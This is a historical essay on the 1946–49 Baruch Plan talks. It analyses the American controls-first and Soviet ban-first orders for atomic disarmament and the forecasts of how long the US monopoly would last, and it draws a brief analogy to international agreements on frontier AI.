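# Who gives up what first: the sequencing problem when a leader offers to share a decisive technology

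## The sequencing problem in outline

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up. On 14 June President Truman's chosen negotiator, the financier Bernard Baruch, told a new United Nations commission that an international authority should take over the dangerous parts of atomic energy everywhere. Once that authority was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had. Five days later Andrei Gromyko, speaking for the Soviet Union, proposed that governments first sign a convention outlawing atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks within three months, then work out how to supervise the ban. According to Williams (2005) in *The Quick and the Dead*, Washington would disarm once the authority could stop anyone else from building a bomb, whereas Moscow wanted it to disarm before the authority existed.

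The talks ran until November 1949 and produced no agreement. The two governments disagreed about several things, but much of the quarrel was over who should give up what first. The same quarrel can arise whenever one state has a technology that others fear and offers to share control of it.

### Terms

A *decisive capability* is a technology that could settle a conflict or dictate its terms if only one side had it. The *leader* is the state that alone has such a capability or is clearly ahead in it. The *follower* is the rival that lacks the capability or trails in it, and that the leader asks to accept limits. In 1946 the United States was the leader and the Soviet Union the follower. The United States did not hold the capability entirely alone, since Britain and Canada shared some of the theory, know-how and access to raw materials, though not the bombs or the main plants.

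A *stage* is a step of the transition that must be completed before the next can begin. In a *controls-first order*, which Baruch proposed, inspection and international control begin before the leader gives up its capability. In a *ban-first order*, which Gromyko proposed, the parties prohibit and destroy the leader's capability before full controls begin. The *breakdown position* is what each side holds if the agreement collapses at a given stage. Most of the argument depends on breakdown positions, because a state deciding whether to enter a long transition has to consider where it would stand if the transition stopped partway.

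### The commission and the proposed authority

The General Assembly created the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 24 January 1946 without a dissenting vote. Its twelve members included every state on the Security Council. According to Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, its mandate was to propose ways of exchanging basic science, confining atomic energy to peaceful uses, eliminating atomic weapons from national armaments, and protecting states that complied from states that cheated. On security matters it answered to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Baruch wanted the commission to recommend an International Atomic Development Authority, which was never created but would have had far more power than a team of inspectors. His speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), proposed that the authority own or manage every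 activity that could threaten world security, license and inspect the rest, and have the sole right to do research on atomic explosives. Any national government found running a dangerous plant would then be in breach, whatever the plant's purpose.

### What inspectors could count and what they could not

An atomic bomb needs fissile material, which is uranium or plutonium whose nuclei can keep splitting in a chain reaction. Producing enough of it takes large plants and a great deal of ore. In early 1946 the State Department's consultants studied whether this production could be controlled, and they reported fairly encouraging findings in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. Uranium is the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction. Thorium can add to the supply of explosive material, but only for someone who already has a good deal of uranium. Rich deposits of either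 occur only under special geological conditions. Inspectors would therefore have a limited number of places to watch, and a stock of material that they could weigh and lock up. The consultants wanted controls on thorium as well, because some uranium might escape the controls.

Two facts complicate the question of order. The commission's scientific committee found that most of the steps towards peaceful atomic energy are also steps towards a bomb, so a treaty that banned only the finished weapon would still allow most of the work needed to build one. Dismantling a bomb also leaves its fissile material behind. Wu describes an exchange in the second year of the talks in which the American delegate said that the real issue was control of the nuclear fuel from dismantled weapons, while the Soviet delegate refused to discuss control apart from destruction, and the two could not agree on what "destruction"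 meant.

Know-how is different because a government can choose when to disclose a design or a theory but cannot take it back. The consultants thought that American theoretical knowledge might save a rival a year or so, or perhaps no significant time. They put more weight on practical experience, which a rival could not get from documents. The permanence of knowledge also helps the leader. Disarmament is less final than it looks, because engineers who have built bombs still know how to build them after the last one has gone.

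### Agreement on the destination, none on the route

The American and Soviet governments had similar stated goals. Both had accepted a mandate that combined the elimination of atomic weapons with safeguards by inspection. The Soviet draft of June 1946 had few provisions for control, but by November Stalin had approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies, according to archive documents described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. The Americans did not dispute that the bombs should eventually be eliminated.

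Baruch and Gromyko also agreed that building a system of control would take years, but they drew opposite conclusions. Baruch inferred that the system would have to arrive in stages, with American disarmament waiting until it worked. Gromyko acknowledged in February 1947 that working out the controls would "inevitably take time", and inferred that the ban must not wait for them. Scrapping bombs is quick by comparison, as the three months in his own draft suggest. If disarmament and controls took equally long, the parties could perhaps have carried them out side by side. Because they don't, one side has to act early and then wait for the other.

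The consultants' chapter on the transition, also in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, separated two kinds of scheduling. Some steps had to come in a fixed order for the plan to work; the authority had to get control of raw materials before it did much else. Other steps, including when the United States would give up its plants and bombs, could follow many schedules that would work equally well, and the choice among them affected only whether governments would accept the plan. The consultants left that choice to negotiation, but they reassured Americans that the main facilities would still be on American soil throughout the transition, so that if the plan broke down, "we shall be in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons."

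That was a sensible thing to tell Washington, but from Moscow's point of view it also fairly described what was wrong with the plan. The table simplifies the two sequences proposed in 1946 and shows where the two sides would stand if the process broke down at any of three points in each.

| Collapse comes after | Controls-first order | Ban-first order |
|---|---|---|
| the opening stage | The leader has its bombs, plants and know-how. The follower has let surveyors into its uranium deposits. | The leader has scrapped its bombs and kept its know-how. The follower has signed a ban and opened nothing. |
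| a middle stage | The leader still has bombs. The follower has opened its plants and put its own programme under the authority. | The leader has no bombs. Controls are incomplete, and any secret work by the follower has had time to advance. |
| the last stage | Neither side has bombs, and the authority's plants stand in several countries. | The same. |

The bottom row is the same under either order and is roughly even between the parties, which is why both could endorse it. The problem is in the rows above it. Under the controls-first order, the follower goes through a period in which collapse would leave it exposed to an armed leader and worse off than if it had never signed. The leader goes through the corresponding period under the ban-first order. A state can sincerely prefer the bottom row to an arms race and still refuse to accept the middle row if it thinks collapse is reasonably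 likely, which was not a paranoid belief in 1946.

Smaller stages help somewhat, because each side then risks less at each one. Bargaining theorists later studied when this is enough. But if the transition ends in disarmament, at some stage the leader must go from having a usable arsenal to not having one. The follower will want to know when that stage will come, while the leader will want to leave the timing open.

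### The two fears

The leader fears that it will disarm and the follower will cheat. The follower might conceal a mine or a plant, or seize one of the authority's plants on its territory. Baruch estimated that a country could have a bomb about twelve months after such a seizure, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. The United States also worried about giving up the bomb quickly even if the Soviet Union kept its word. It had sent most of its wartime army home and was relying on the bomb to make up for it, while the Soviet Union had kept large forces, so giving up the bomb quickly would have shifted the military balance.

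A partial reply to this fear is that a disarmed United States would still have had the experience and, unless the treaty removed them, the plants to make bombs, so it could probably have rebuilt its arsenal before a follower with no bomb caught up. This reply is weaker the closer the follower is to a bomb, and it doesn't address the Soviet army.

The follower fears that it will open up and the leader will then stop halfway. Inspectors would learn where the follower's uranium and factories were, its bomb project would end or pass to the authority, and then the leader would find some reason why the next stage could not begin. Gromyko came close to saying this in a speech recorded in the UN Security Council's *Security Council Official Records* (1947). He complained that the American proposals put off the ban indefinitely and aimed at a monopoly for one country, and that some people meant to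 use continued bomb production to pressure other nations in the meantime.

The American texts support Gromyko on this point, though much of what he said was propaganda. The letter that accompanied the consultants' report left the date for ending bomb production to the American government. The commission's majority later said only that weapons should be given up at the stage which would "clearly signify to the world" that the safeguards protected everyone. No document named that stage. Under the majority's plan, the commission would decide when a stage was complete, and it had just backed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. A follower would therefore have to trust the leader's good faith and the judgement of the leader's supporters.

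Gromyko's proposed order had the same flaw in reverse. Once the United States had destroyed its bombs, nothing would have obliged the Soviet Union to sign a second agreement admitting inspectors. Wu notes that the Soviet Union itself acknowledged that such an agreement could not be guaranteed.

Political scientists call this a *commitment problem*, in which a bargain both sides would prefer fails because nobody can hold one of them to its promise later. In the controls-first order, the doubtful promise is the leader's promise to disarm. In the ban-first order, it is the follower's promise to accept inspection.

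A better schedule would not necessarily have saved the talks. Baruch also wanted to abolish the veto over punishments for violators, which the Soviet Union would not accept, and there is good reason to doubt that Stalin wanted any agreement. The Wilson Center quotes Gromyko as saying, forty years later, that Stalin would never have given up building his own bomb. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* recounts that in October 1946 a Soviet diplomat, A. A. Sobolev, privately told one of Baruch's aides that the Soviet government wanted to pursue its policies free of outside control. American officials considered no concessions on the staged plan. The talks illustrate quite clearly how the order of steps can block a deal, though they provide little evidence on whether this one could have been reached.

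### Why the question has come back

Artificial intelligence has revived the question because some researchers and officials expect AI to become a decisive capability, and because one country is ahead in it. *Frontier models* are the most capable AI systems in existence at a given time. *Compute* is the chips and data centres used to train and run AI models. It is bulky and expensive, and inspectors could in principle count it as they could count uranium plants. *Weights* are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy and enough compute can run the model, so in that respect weights are more like know-how than like uranium. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a treaty that caps training compute and assumes that American models stay about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. He argues that what each signatory wants from such a treaty may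 depend sensitively on that gap. A seven-month lead is a much weaker position than a monopoly, and a leader that pauses to negotiate could use up a good part of it. The follower's complaint has changed less from the nuclear case. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports the argument of Boudreaux and colleagues that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one nation's technological advantage. Draft texts already exist, such as the annotated treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

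A leader offering to share a decisive technology has to specify when it will hand over the capability and what its rivals must give up first. It is harder to determine whether any order of steps would suit both sides.

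## 1945 to 1948: the American stages and the Soviet demand for the reverse order

The American policy of stages began as a rule about sharing atomic secrets. On 3 October 1945 Truman promised Congress that the coming talks with Britain and Canada would not cover the manufacture of the bomb. On 15 November he and the British and Canadian prime ministers, Clement Attlee and W. L. Mackenzie King, issued a joint declaration on atomic energy. They offered to exchange basic science with any country that would do the same, but withheld knowledge of practical applications until there were enforceable safeguards, because much of it would also help someone make a bomb. They also asked the United Nations to set up a commission that would proceed "by separate stages", each of which should "develop the necessary confidence of the world before the next stage is undertaken."

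Taken literally, that sentence describes how a committee should work through its business and doesn't mention bombs or who should give them up. The Soviet Union accepted the wording at the Moscow conference of foreign ministers in December. Wu describes this as part of a trade in which the Americans got their stages and the Russians got a commission closely tied to the Security Council. The General Assembly then copied the wording into its resolution of January 1946. So the Soviet government had agreed to stages before anybody had worked out what they would be stages of. When Baruch told the commission in June that control would have to arrive in successive steps, he stretched the resolution's meaning a little by citing it as his authority.

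### The chapter the consultants did not want to write

In January 1946 Secretary of State James Byrnes appointed a committee, chaired by his under secretary, Dean Acheson, to prepare the American position. The other members were Vannevar Bush, who had run the government's wartime research office; James Conant, the president of Harvard; General Leslie Groves, who had led the project that built the bomb; and John McCloy, a former assistant secretary of war. Byrnes asked them to study the safeguards "necessary to protect this Government". They gave the technical work to a board of consultants. David Lilienthal of the Tennessee Valley Authority led the board, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer was a member.

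The consultants saw their job as designing a system that would work once it existed. The draft they gave the committee in early March did not satisfy Bush, Conant or Groves, because it included little about the transition except that a survey of raw materials had to come first.

Bush's argument rested on the shrinking of the American army. Nearly seven million men had left it by April 1946, and about 1.4 million remained at the end of June. Bush argued that if the control system arrived in a single step, the United States would lose its main source of military power and the Soviet Union, with its large army, would come out ahead, even if nobody cheated. This is an odd argument for stages. Giving up the bomb in the fifth year of a transition instead of the first would leave the same imbalance unless the United States had rebuilt its army or the Soviet Union had cut its own, and no stage of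 the atomic plan dealt with armies. Bush's argument instead supports keeping the bomb until something outside the plan changes, which is roughly what Gromyko later accused the Americans of wanting.

Acheson also saw the early stages as a test. Once everyone was "playing pool" in the first phase, the authority could go on to the second, and if the first revealed bad faith, it would stop there. The test is better the more the first stage demands, because a government that means to cheat later will readily comply with an easy requirement. Opening its uranium deposits to foreign surveyors would have been a real concession for the Soviet Union, so Washington could have learned something from its compliance. Acheson also expected crises with the Soviet Union, and he thought that a quarrel unrelated to atomic energy might wreck the arrangement halfway. He did not want the United States to have given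 up its lead by then. This was a reasonable worry, given the civil war in Greece and the communist governments taking over in Eastern Europe.

He and Conant did not expect much even of the finished system. They described it as a "warning device", which would alert other countries that somebody had started on a bomb and leave them to respond. If the finished system can only warn, its designers will want to be well armed while it is still being built.

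The committee disagreed about how much detail to give about the stages. Groves wanted as much as possible, so that readers could see "where the American people would come out if someone suddenly doublecrossed them." Bush wanted the stages clear enough to make the plan acceptable. Wu suggests that Bush was thinking of foreign governments, which might then believe that the United States meant to give up its monopoly. A schedule that reassured one of these audiences may well have alarmed the other.

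The consultants did not want to write a section on stages. They had no illusions about the Soviet government, and they accepted that the change would have to come in orderly steps. But they thought it bad tactics to write distrust of other countries into an opening document, and they wanted the stages to emerge from the negotiation so that the plan would not carry a "made-in-America stamp". Lilienthal questioned whether anyone in the room was competent to set stages. The consultants gave in because somebody else would write the section if they refused. As a compromise, the section would treat stages in a "speculative way".

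### What the schedule fixed and what it left open

That section fixed only the authority's first major task, surveying the world's uranium and thorium and bringing them under its control. In the text that Atomic Archive reproduces, the consultants also suggested early work on laboratories, planning boards and contacts with national research bodies. They thought the authority might need to start keeping accounts of the American production plants in its earliest days, one of the few early steps that would have involved American facilities.

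Everything else could come later. The consultants listed what the United States would eventually have to close, hand over or see matched abroad:

- its supplies of raw material
- the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford that made the explosive material
- its stock of bombs
- its stock of fissile material
- the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos

They mentioned two ways of timing a step but did not choose between them. The charter could set a number of years, or make the step wait until the authority had certified that it controlled the raw materials.

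Acheson's committee went a little further in the letter of 17 March 1946 that opens the consultants' study, officially titled *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946). The committee set out four points at which the United States would release information. Other governments would learn enough to judge the plan while they were discussing it. The authority would receive most of the remaining science once it existed, industrial know-how when it was ready to run production plants, and knowledge of how to build a bomb only at the last stage, when it took over research on explosives. Control of physical things would follow a similar path, from raw materials to industrial production and then to explosives.

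In its letter, the committee was careful to promise only that the United States would stop making bombs "at some stage", on a date that Washington would choose. The plan did not require a halt even when the authority began work. This seems to conflict with the chapter that the letter introduced, in which the consultants had written that international negotiation would schedule the end of the American plants, laboratory and stocks. The two can be reconciled, since Washington would have had to ratify whatever the negotiators agreed. But a Soviet official who read the letter could fairly conclude that the schedule left out the step he cared about most.

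Baruch was more definite in June, and his version was worse for the follower. In the speech that Atomic Archive reproduces, he offered no American concession on the bombs until a control system, with punishments in place, had been "agreed upon and put into effective operation". He promised to yield national control of atomic "activities" as each stage required it, but he attached no cut in the stockpile to any stage short of a working system. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, an official history, describes a better offer than the one in the speech: a series of cuts in the arsenal, each following a completed stage of control.

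Baruch also told the commission that before a country gives up a winning weapon, it needs a guarantee of safety against biological and chemical weapons too, and perhaps against war itself. This may have been rhetoric, but if he meant it, the United States would have kept its bombs for a very long time.

In July Baruch's delegation circulated three memoranda giving details of the proposal. In the first, the Americans agreed that the charter should specify when, and on what conditions, national possession of atomic weapons would become illegal, but they suggested no date or conditions. The same month Truman wrote to Baruch that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that the rest of the world "can't arm against us." This was a very strict test, because other countries could promise not to arm, and satisfy inspectors, and still be able to arm. Lilienthal and Acheson had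 already told Baruch's group that absolute security was unattainable.

### Gromyko's draft

The Soviet proposal, Gromyko's *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946), runs to three pages in the United Nations catalogue. Gromyko quoted its main obligations two years later at the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948). The parties would not use atomic weapons in any circumstances, would prohibit making and storing them, and would destroy all their stocks, finished or unfinished, within three months of the convention's entry into force. Each government would also have six months to pass laws with severe penalties for violators.

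Later writers disagree about the deadline for destroying existing weapons, probably because there were two deadlines. The encyclopedia article *Baruch Plan* (Cosentino and Cox) gives six months, which was the deadline for the criminal laws, but the correct figure is three months. It is less clear when the three months were to begin. The Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), in a cable home on the evening of the speech, counted them from signature, but in the quotation from Gromyko they run from entry into force. The difference matters somewhat, because ratification takes time and the United States could have kept its bombs in the meantime.

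Gromyko addressed control in his second proposal, which called for two committees. One would consider the exchange of scientific information. The Australians noted that he included industrial production methods and the location of raw materials under this heading, so he was asking to discuss at the outset some of what Acheson's committee wanted to hold back until the authority was ready to run plants. The other committee would consider how to prevent the harmful use of atomic energy, including draft agreements, the policing of production, the organisation of control, and sanctions.

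Accounts differ on how far this would have delayed control. In the Department of Energy's account, Gromyko wanted governments to consider enforcement only after they had carried out the convention. The Australian summary suggests that the second committee could have started work on the convention and its enforcement at the same time, with only the obligations taking effect in sequence. Either way, the United States would have had to destroy its stocks before any country was obliged to admit an inspector.

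Gromyko and his colleagues defended this order on several grounds. They argued that the talks could not be fair while the United States could use its monopoly to coerce other countries into accepting its plan. They also accused the Americans of hypocrisy. In July 1946, according to a press report headed *Soviet's Proposal*, Gromyko told the commission's control committee that making atomic weapons was incompatible with the principle of using atomic energy only for peaceful purposes. He had a point, since the Americans went on making bombs throughout the talks.

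His most developed argument, made to the Security Council in June 1948, was that the purpose of control is to enforce a ban, so the controllers have nothing to do until governments have decided on the ban. He was right, but it follows only that the ban must come first in the text of the treaty, not that the bombs must be destroyed first. A treaty can define the prohibition in its first article and schedule the destruction of the last bomb for its tenth year. The Americans did not dispute the need for a ban. In a text of December 1946, which survives in Russian in a telegram published by the Wilson Center (1946), they called a ban on atomic weapons an essential part of any control system and added only that it would not be enough on its own.

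When his opponents objected that somebody might break a ban that had no controls, Gromyko replied that any international agreement could be broken, and that governments still made them. That is a reasonable answer for most treaties. If one country raises a tariff it promised to cut, the other can raise its own. But the Americans worried that a country that had scrapped its bombs would not have time to respond when it discovered a violation. Gromyko's only answer was that measures of control could supplement the ban.

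### "Disposal" and "destruction"

In the second year of the talks, a difference in drafting led to a disagreement over what "destruction" meant. The commission's majority had recommended the "disposal" of bombs, meaning taking the mechanism apart and putting the nuclear fuel to peaceful use. A Soviet amendment called for the "destruction" of finished and unfinished weapons and left out the fuel. The Soviet delegates agreed that nobody should destroy the fuel, but their amendment made no provision for who should have it.

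A country that holds the fuel can make another bomb much sooner than one that has to start from ore. In the American order, there would be an authority to receive the fuel by the time the United States took its bombs apart. In the Soviet order, the United States would have had to destroy its bombs within three months, before such an authority existed, so the fuel would most likely have stayed in American hands. Moscow might have argued that the ban on "unfinished" weapons covered the fuel, but its own delegates had conceded that the fuel should not be destroyed. The ban-first order, as drafted, would therefore have left the United States with nearly everything it needed to rebuild its bombs.

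The draft's second gap was that, with no inspectors in place, the Soviet Union would have had to take Washington's word that it had destroyed every bomb. A government as suspicious as Stalin's can't have put much value on that. Moscow may well have wanted the ban mainly for its political effect, to make the bomb harder to use as a threat. This fits Wu's view that the Soviet Union was trying to reduce the bomb's influence in diplomacy while working hard to build its own.

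### Who would declare a stage complete

The commission's majority stated its position on timing in December 1946 and repeated it word for word in its third report in May 1948. One treaty would cover the whole programme and set a schedule for moving from stage to stage. The commission would supervise the transition and be "empowered to determine when a particular stage or stages have been completed" and when the next should start. Columbia Journalism School's *1946* also lists this power among the recommendations, along with the majority's view that outlawing national weapons was essential but only one aspect of the treaty.

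The rules in the UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Report to the Security Council* (1946) had a majority of members settle every decision. The Soviet representative took no part in discussing the draft of that report. The Polish representative thought the Commission should not issue any report until the permanent members of the Security Council had agreed on principles. The majority issued it anyway, which cannot have reassured the Soviet government about how the Commission would handle the American stages.

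The Soviet Union could expect to lose most votes in such a commission. But the right to block a decision would not have given it what it needed. Blocking lets a government prevent the next stage from starting. The Soviet Union's problem in a controls-first order was that it might have opened its mines and then found the United States in no hurry to move on. It needed some way to make the next stage start. A date in the treaty would have done this, or a test so plain that the majority could not fudge it, such as the completed survey of an agreed list of deposits. (The veto dispute that took up so much of the talks was about punishing violators, not about stages.)

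Baruch told the commission that the charter could fix the stages specifically, which in principle allowed for a date for giving up the bombs, but the Americans never proposed one. By 1948 the majority held that more detail would serve no useful purpose until governments agreed on the basic principles of control. The Soviet delegates kept asking when the bombs would be given up and what assurance they had of it. In 1947 they had also proposed amendments that raised the question of whether there should be one treaty or several and, if several, which should come first, but the commission did not accept them. The two sides therefore could not agree on who should go first in either disarming or negotiating.

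### The offer of simultaneous conventions

Gromyko was still defending the ban-first order in June 1948. The Soviet position changed that autumn, when the General Assembly took up the commission's reports. Andrei Vyshinsky, speaking for the Soviet Union, denied that his government had ever thought a ban enough by itself. He attacked the majority plan for postponing everything essential, but said the Soviet Union would now accept a ban and a control system that took effect at the same time. The Assembly instead approved the majority plan by 40 votes to 6, with 4 abstentions.

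The 1948 Soviet offer was a real concession because it would have legally bound the Soviet Union to accept control from the day the ban took effect. The 1946 draft would have required the United States to disarm with no guarantee of a second agreement on control.

Two conventions can take effect on the same day but be fully carried out years apart. If the United States had to destroy its bombs within three months, as in the original draft, it would have finished long before the authority had found the world's uranium, recruited inspectors and taken charge of the plants. Simultaneous entry into force would then have produced something close to the ban-first order, with a stronger Soviet promise attached. To avoid this, the parties would have had to slow the destruction to the pace of the controls, scrapping an agreed number of bombs for an agreed number of plants opened. Neither Vyshinsky's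 offer nor the majority plan included such a ratio.

The two sides also meant different things by control. The Soviet delegation would accept periodic inspections, but it opposed stationing inspectors permanently in any country. The Americans thought the Soviet scheme was "concerned chiefly with bookkeeping and reports", and the majority complained that it virtually ignored the search for undeclared plants. Americans who took that view had little reason to care whether such controls came before the ban or on the same day. In January 1952, the Soviet Union again offered to have the ban and the controls take effect simultaneously, but by then it had its own bombs and the question of order had changed.

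### Where a collapse would have left each side

Neither government published a full list of stages. The table below takes the controls-first stages from Acheson's letter and the ban-first stages from Gromyko's two proposals. It assumes that both sides kept the agreement until it collapsed, except that the Soviet Union may have hidden some plants where nobody was looking.

| Last stage completed | What the United States holds | What the Soviet Union holds |
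|---|---|---|
| Controls-first: raw materials | All its bombs, plants and laboratories, with production continuing. It has released some theory and let the authority control its ore. | A large army and some American theory. The authority knows where its uranium is and controls the supply, so a national bomb project would be short of ore. |
| Controls-first: industrial production | Its existing bombs and the knowledge of how to build them. The authority runs the production plants on American soil. | A large army and American industrial know-how, but no national project. There may be an authority plant on its territory that it could seize. |
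| Controls-first: explosives | No bombs. It has people who have built them, and authority plants it could seize. | A large army and authority plants it could seize, but less experience. |
| Ban-first: destruction of stocks | No bombs. It has the fuel from them, the plants and the staff. | A large army, and a bomb project that no foreigner has inspected. |
| Ban-first: partial control | No bombs. Its fuel and plants are coming under inspection, and its weapons staff are finding other work. | A large army. Inspectors visit the plants it has declared, and any others have had longer to make progress. |
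| Ban-first: full control | As in the controls-first order. | As in the controls-first order. |

Gromyko charged that the American plan would give one country a lasting advantage, and the first row gives his charge a good deal of support. At that stage the United States would have lost almost nothing it could use in a war, while the Soviet Union would have lost the secrecy of its deposits and the free use of its own ore. American policymakers assumed that the monopoly was temporary, since without a treaty the Soviet Union would sooner or later build a bomb. It might not have built one under a treaty stuck at its first stage, so the United States could have made its lead last much longer by stalling. The Soviet Union could have walked out, but it would have lost time, and American planners would have known where to look for its uranium.

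The second row is better for Moscow than Soviet speakers admitted. Baruch estimated that a country would need several years to build a bomb from nothing, but only twelve months if it seized an authority plant. If the deal had collapsed with one of these plants on Soviet soil, the Soviet Union might well have been closer to a bomb than when it signed. It would have been most exposed between the arrival of the surveyors and the completion of its first authority plant. American negotiators could have shortened that period by offering to build the plant early. The consultants did promise an eventual geographical balance, but the plan's stages did not specify when construction would start.

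The Soviet reading was right about what the American plan permitted, but it is not good evidence of what the Americans intended. A commission that moved quickly through the stages could have proved that reading wrong.

Baruch replied to the Soviet demand in a speech at Freedom House in New York in October 1946, asking why America alone should have to make sacrifices by way of "unilateral disarmament". The phrase accurately describes the fourth row, though any ban in 1946 would have disarmed only the United States, since no other country had bombs. It overstates the American loss, because the United States would have kept the means to rebuild. Until it did so, however, it would have been weaker in a crisis, because the Soviet army would have counted for more while the bombs were in pieces. Bush had worried about this all along. By the fifth row, the American advantage in rebuilding would have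 shrunk too, especially if Soviet scientists had been working somewhere that inspectors did not visit.

Baruch also appealed in that speech to "equality of sacrifice", an unwise standard to invoke because the Soviet Union makes most of the sacrifices in the first stage of his plan.

One possible compromise between the two orders was for the United States to keep its existing bombs but stop making new ones on the day the authority opened. It would have given up little if the plan collapsed early, and it would have partly met the complaint that it was building bombs while discussing their abolition. Franklin Lindsay, an aide to Baruch, considered a halt in production in October 1946, after his private conversation with the Soviet diplomat Sobolev, and concluded that it would do nothing to make the Russians accept inspection. One conversation is weak evidence for so general a conclusion. But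 if Sobolev was accurately describing his government's position when he told Lindsay that it wanted no outside control, rearranging the stages would not have helped, because every sequence in the table ends with inspectors in the Soviet Union.

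## 1945 to 1949: how long the atomic monopoly was expected to last

The appeal of any sequence depended on how long the Soviet Union would need to build its own bomb. If it needed twenty years, it had much to gain from American disarmament and Washington could take its time, but if it needed only four, the monopoly might end on its own before a transition of several years was complete. American guesses ranged from two years to never, and the Soviet Union took a little over four years.

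### The forecasts

Vannevar Bush and James Conant made one of the first estimates in September 1944, before anyone had tested a bomb. According to OSTI, the US Department of Energy's technical information office, they thought the Soviet Union could develop one in three or four years. Bush suspected that Roosevelt meant to keep the bomb between the United States and Britain after the war, and he feared this would provoke the Soviets into an extraordinary effort. If that fear was justified, a leader can shorten its own monopoly by hoarding the technology, because doing so gives the follower a reason to hurry.

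Secretary of War Henry Stimson was vaguer when he briefed Truman in April 1945. In his *Memorandum discussed with the President* (1945), he wrote that no other country could reach the American position for some years, but that the United States would almost certainly not keep it indefinitely.

In *The Franck Report* that June, seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory gave more specific estimates (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). They thought that once the United States had shown the world a bomb, other nations might take three or four years to overcome its head start, or eight or ten years to catch up if the Americans kept working hard. Secrecy would not help for long, since Russian physicists had understood the basic facts by 1940. The scientists also doubted that anyone could corner the uranium, because the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the earth's land and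 would probably find some. Partly on these grounds, they argued against using the bomb early. Until it was demonstrated, rivals would have to enter the race without knowing that it worked.

General Groves relied on manufacturers' estimates. Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, describes the estimates they gave him and the Interim Committee, a group of officials and scientists advising on nuclear policy. The president of DuPont thought the Soviets would need at least four or five years to build a plant like the one at Hanford, even with the basic plans. The president of Westinghouse estimated at least three years for a full electromagnetic separation plant, assuming help from captured Germans. A vice president of Union Carbide estimated at least ten years for a gaseous diffusion plant. The committee concluded that the American lead in production was three to ten years, according to the official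 history on Atomic Archive. A follower needs only one route to a bomb, so the lower estimates should probably have counted for more.

Groves gave three different forecasts in three months, according to the historian Michael Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* In September 1945 he allowed three years for the science and five years of major effort for the industrial problems. In October he told the House of Representatives it would take five to twenty years. In November he told the Senate it would take fifteen to twenty years, and probably twenty, if the Soviets worked in complete secrecy.

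The physicists Leo Szilard, Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz all guessed that the atomic monopoly would last five or six years. But Arthur Compton, who had directed the Chicago laboratory, said in 1948 that he would not be surprised if the Soviets had no bomb before 1970. Oppenheimer wrote the same year that they would not have one "for a long time to come", and later called this a bad guess.

The Office of Reports and Estimates produced the official intelligence forecasts and became notorious for them. In *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, Steury (2005) traces these forecasts from October 1946 and finds that they became more precise but less accurate over time.

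| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Expected first Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| September 1944 | Bush and Conant | 1947 or 1948 |
| June 1945 | Franck and colleagues | 1948 or 1949, counting from Hiroshima |
| October 1945 | Szilard | 1951 |
| November 1945 | Groves | 1960 to 1965, if built in secrecy |
| 1946 | Bethe and Seitz | about 1951 |
| October 1946 | Office of Reports and Estimates | 1950 to 1953 |
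| December 1947 | Office of Reports and Estimates | almost certainly not before 1951, and doubtful before 1953 |
| July 1948 | British Joint Intelligence Committee | January 1951 |
| July 1948 | CIA | mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |

The CIA repeated its previous forecast on 24 August 1949. The Soviet Union tested a bomb five days later, on 29 August. Truman announced on 23 September that the United States had evidence of an atomic explosion in the Soviet Union, and some accounts mistakenly give that date for the test. The monopoly had lasted just over four years from the first American test on 16 July 1945.

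### Why most of the forecasts were too long

Gordin points out that people with more access to secrets tended to forecast a longer monopoly, and that the shorter forecasts were closer to the truth. Insiders' forecasts were longer partly because of what they knew about uranium. Groves ran the Combined Development Trust, an Anglo-American body that bought up ore. He reported in a secret letter of December 1945 that the trust's countries controlled 97 per cent of the output of the countries then producing uranium (Groves, 1945), which most outside forecasters didn't know.

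The same letter contains a good argument against Groves's own forecast. Looking ten years or more ahead, he estimated that Russia and Argentina held 65 per cent of the large deposits of poor ore that somebody might mine regardless of cost. He thought the Russian ore would probably stay out of reach "unless costs of production are completely disregarded," but Stalin was quite willing to disregard those costs.

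By 1946 the Soviets were mining usable uranium deposits in the Urals. Western analysts had no direct evidence of these mines, but Steury describes a strong clue that they misread. A chemical works at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium to the Soviet Union each month, while the whole United States made three to five tons a year. So much calcium could plausibly be used only to extract uranium metal from ore, and it was enough to produce up to 60 tons of metal a month. Prewar geological surveys indicated that the Soviets did not have that much ore, so the analysts concluded that the programme must be going badly. Their report of June 1947 gave January 1950 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb, if Soviet progress matched the American pace. They treated that date as the worst case, but it was only four months later than the actual first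 Soviet test.

Summerscales notes in *The Race to Nonproliferation* (2026) that uranium later proved more plentiful everywhere than expected. This was a problem for both the forecasts and the American plan, which was to begin with a survey of the world's ore.

Groves was right about the industrial obstacles. According to Gordin, the ore shortage and the ruined economy slowed the Soviet project most. But Groves was estimating what such an economy could do under normal conditions, and Stalin could divert resources from civilian needs and take factories from Eastern Europe. Houghton calls the mistake mirror-imaging, because Groves expected the Soviets to build the bomb the way the Americans had. The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948) similarly relied on American, British and Canadian experience to project Soviet progress.

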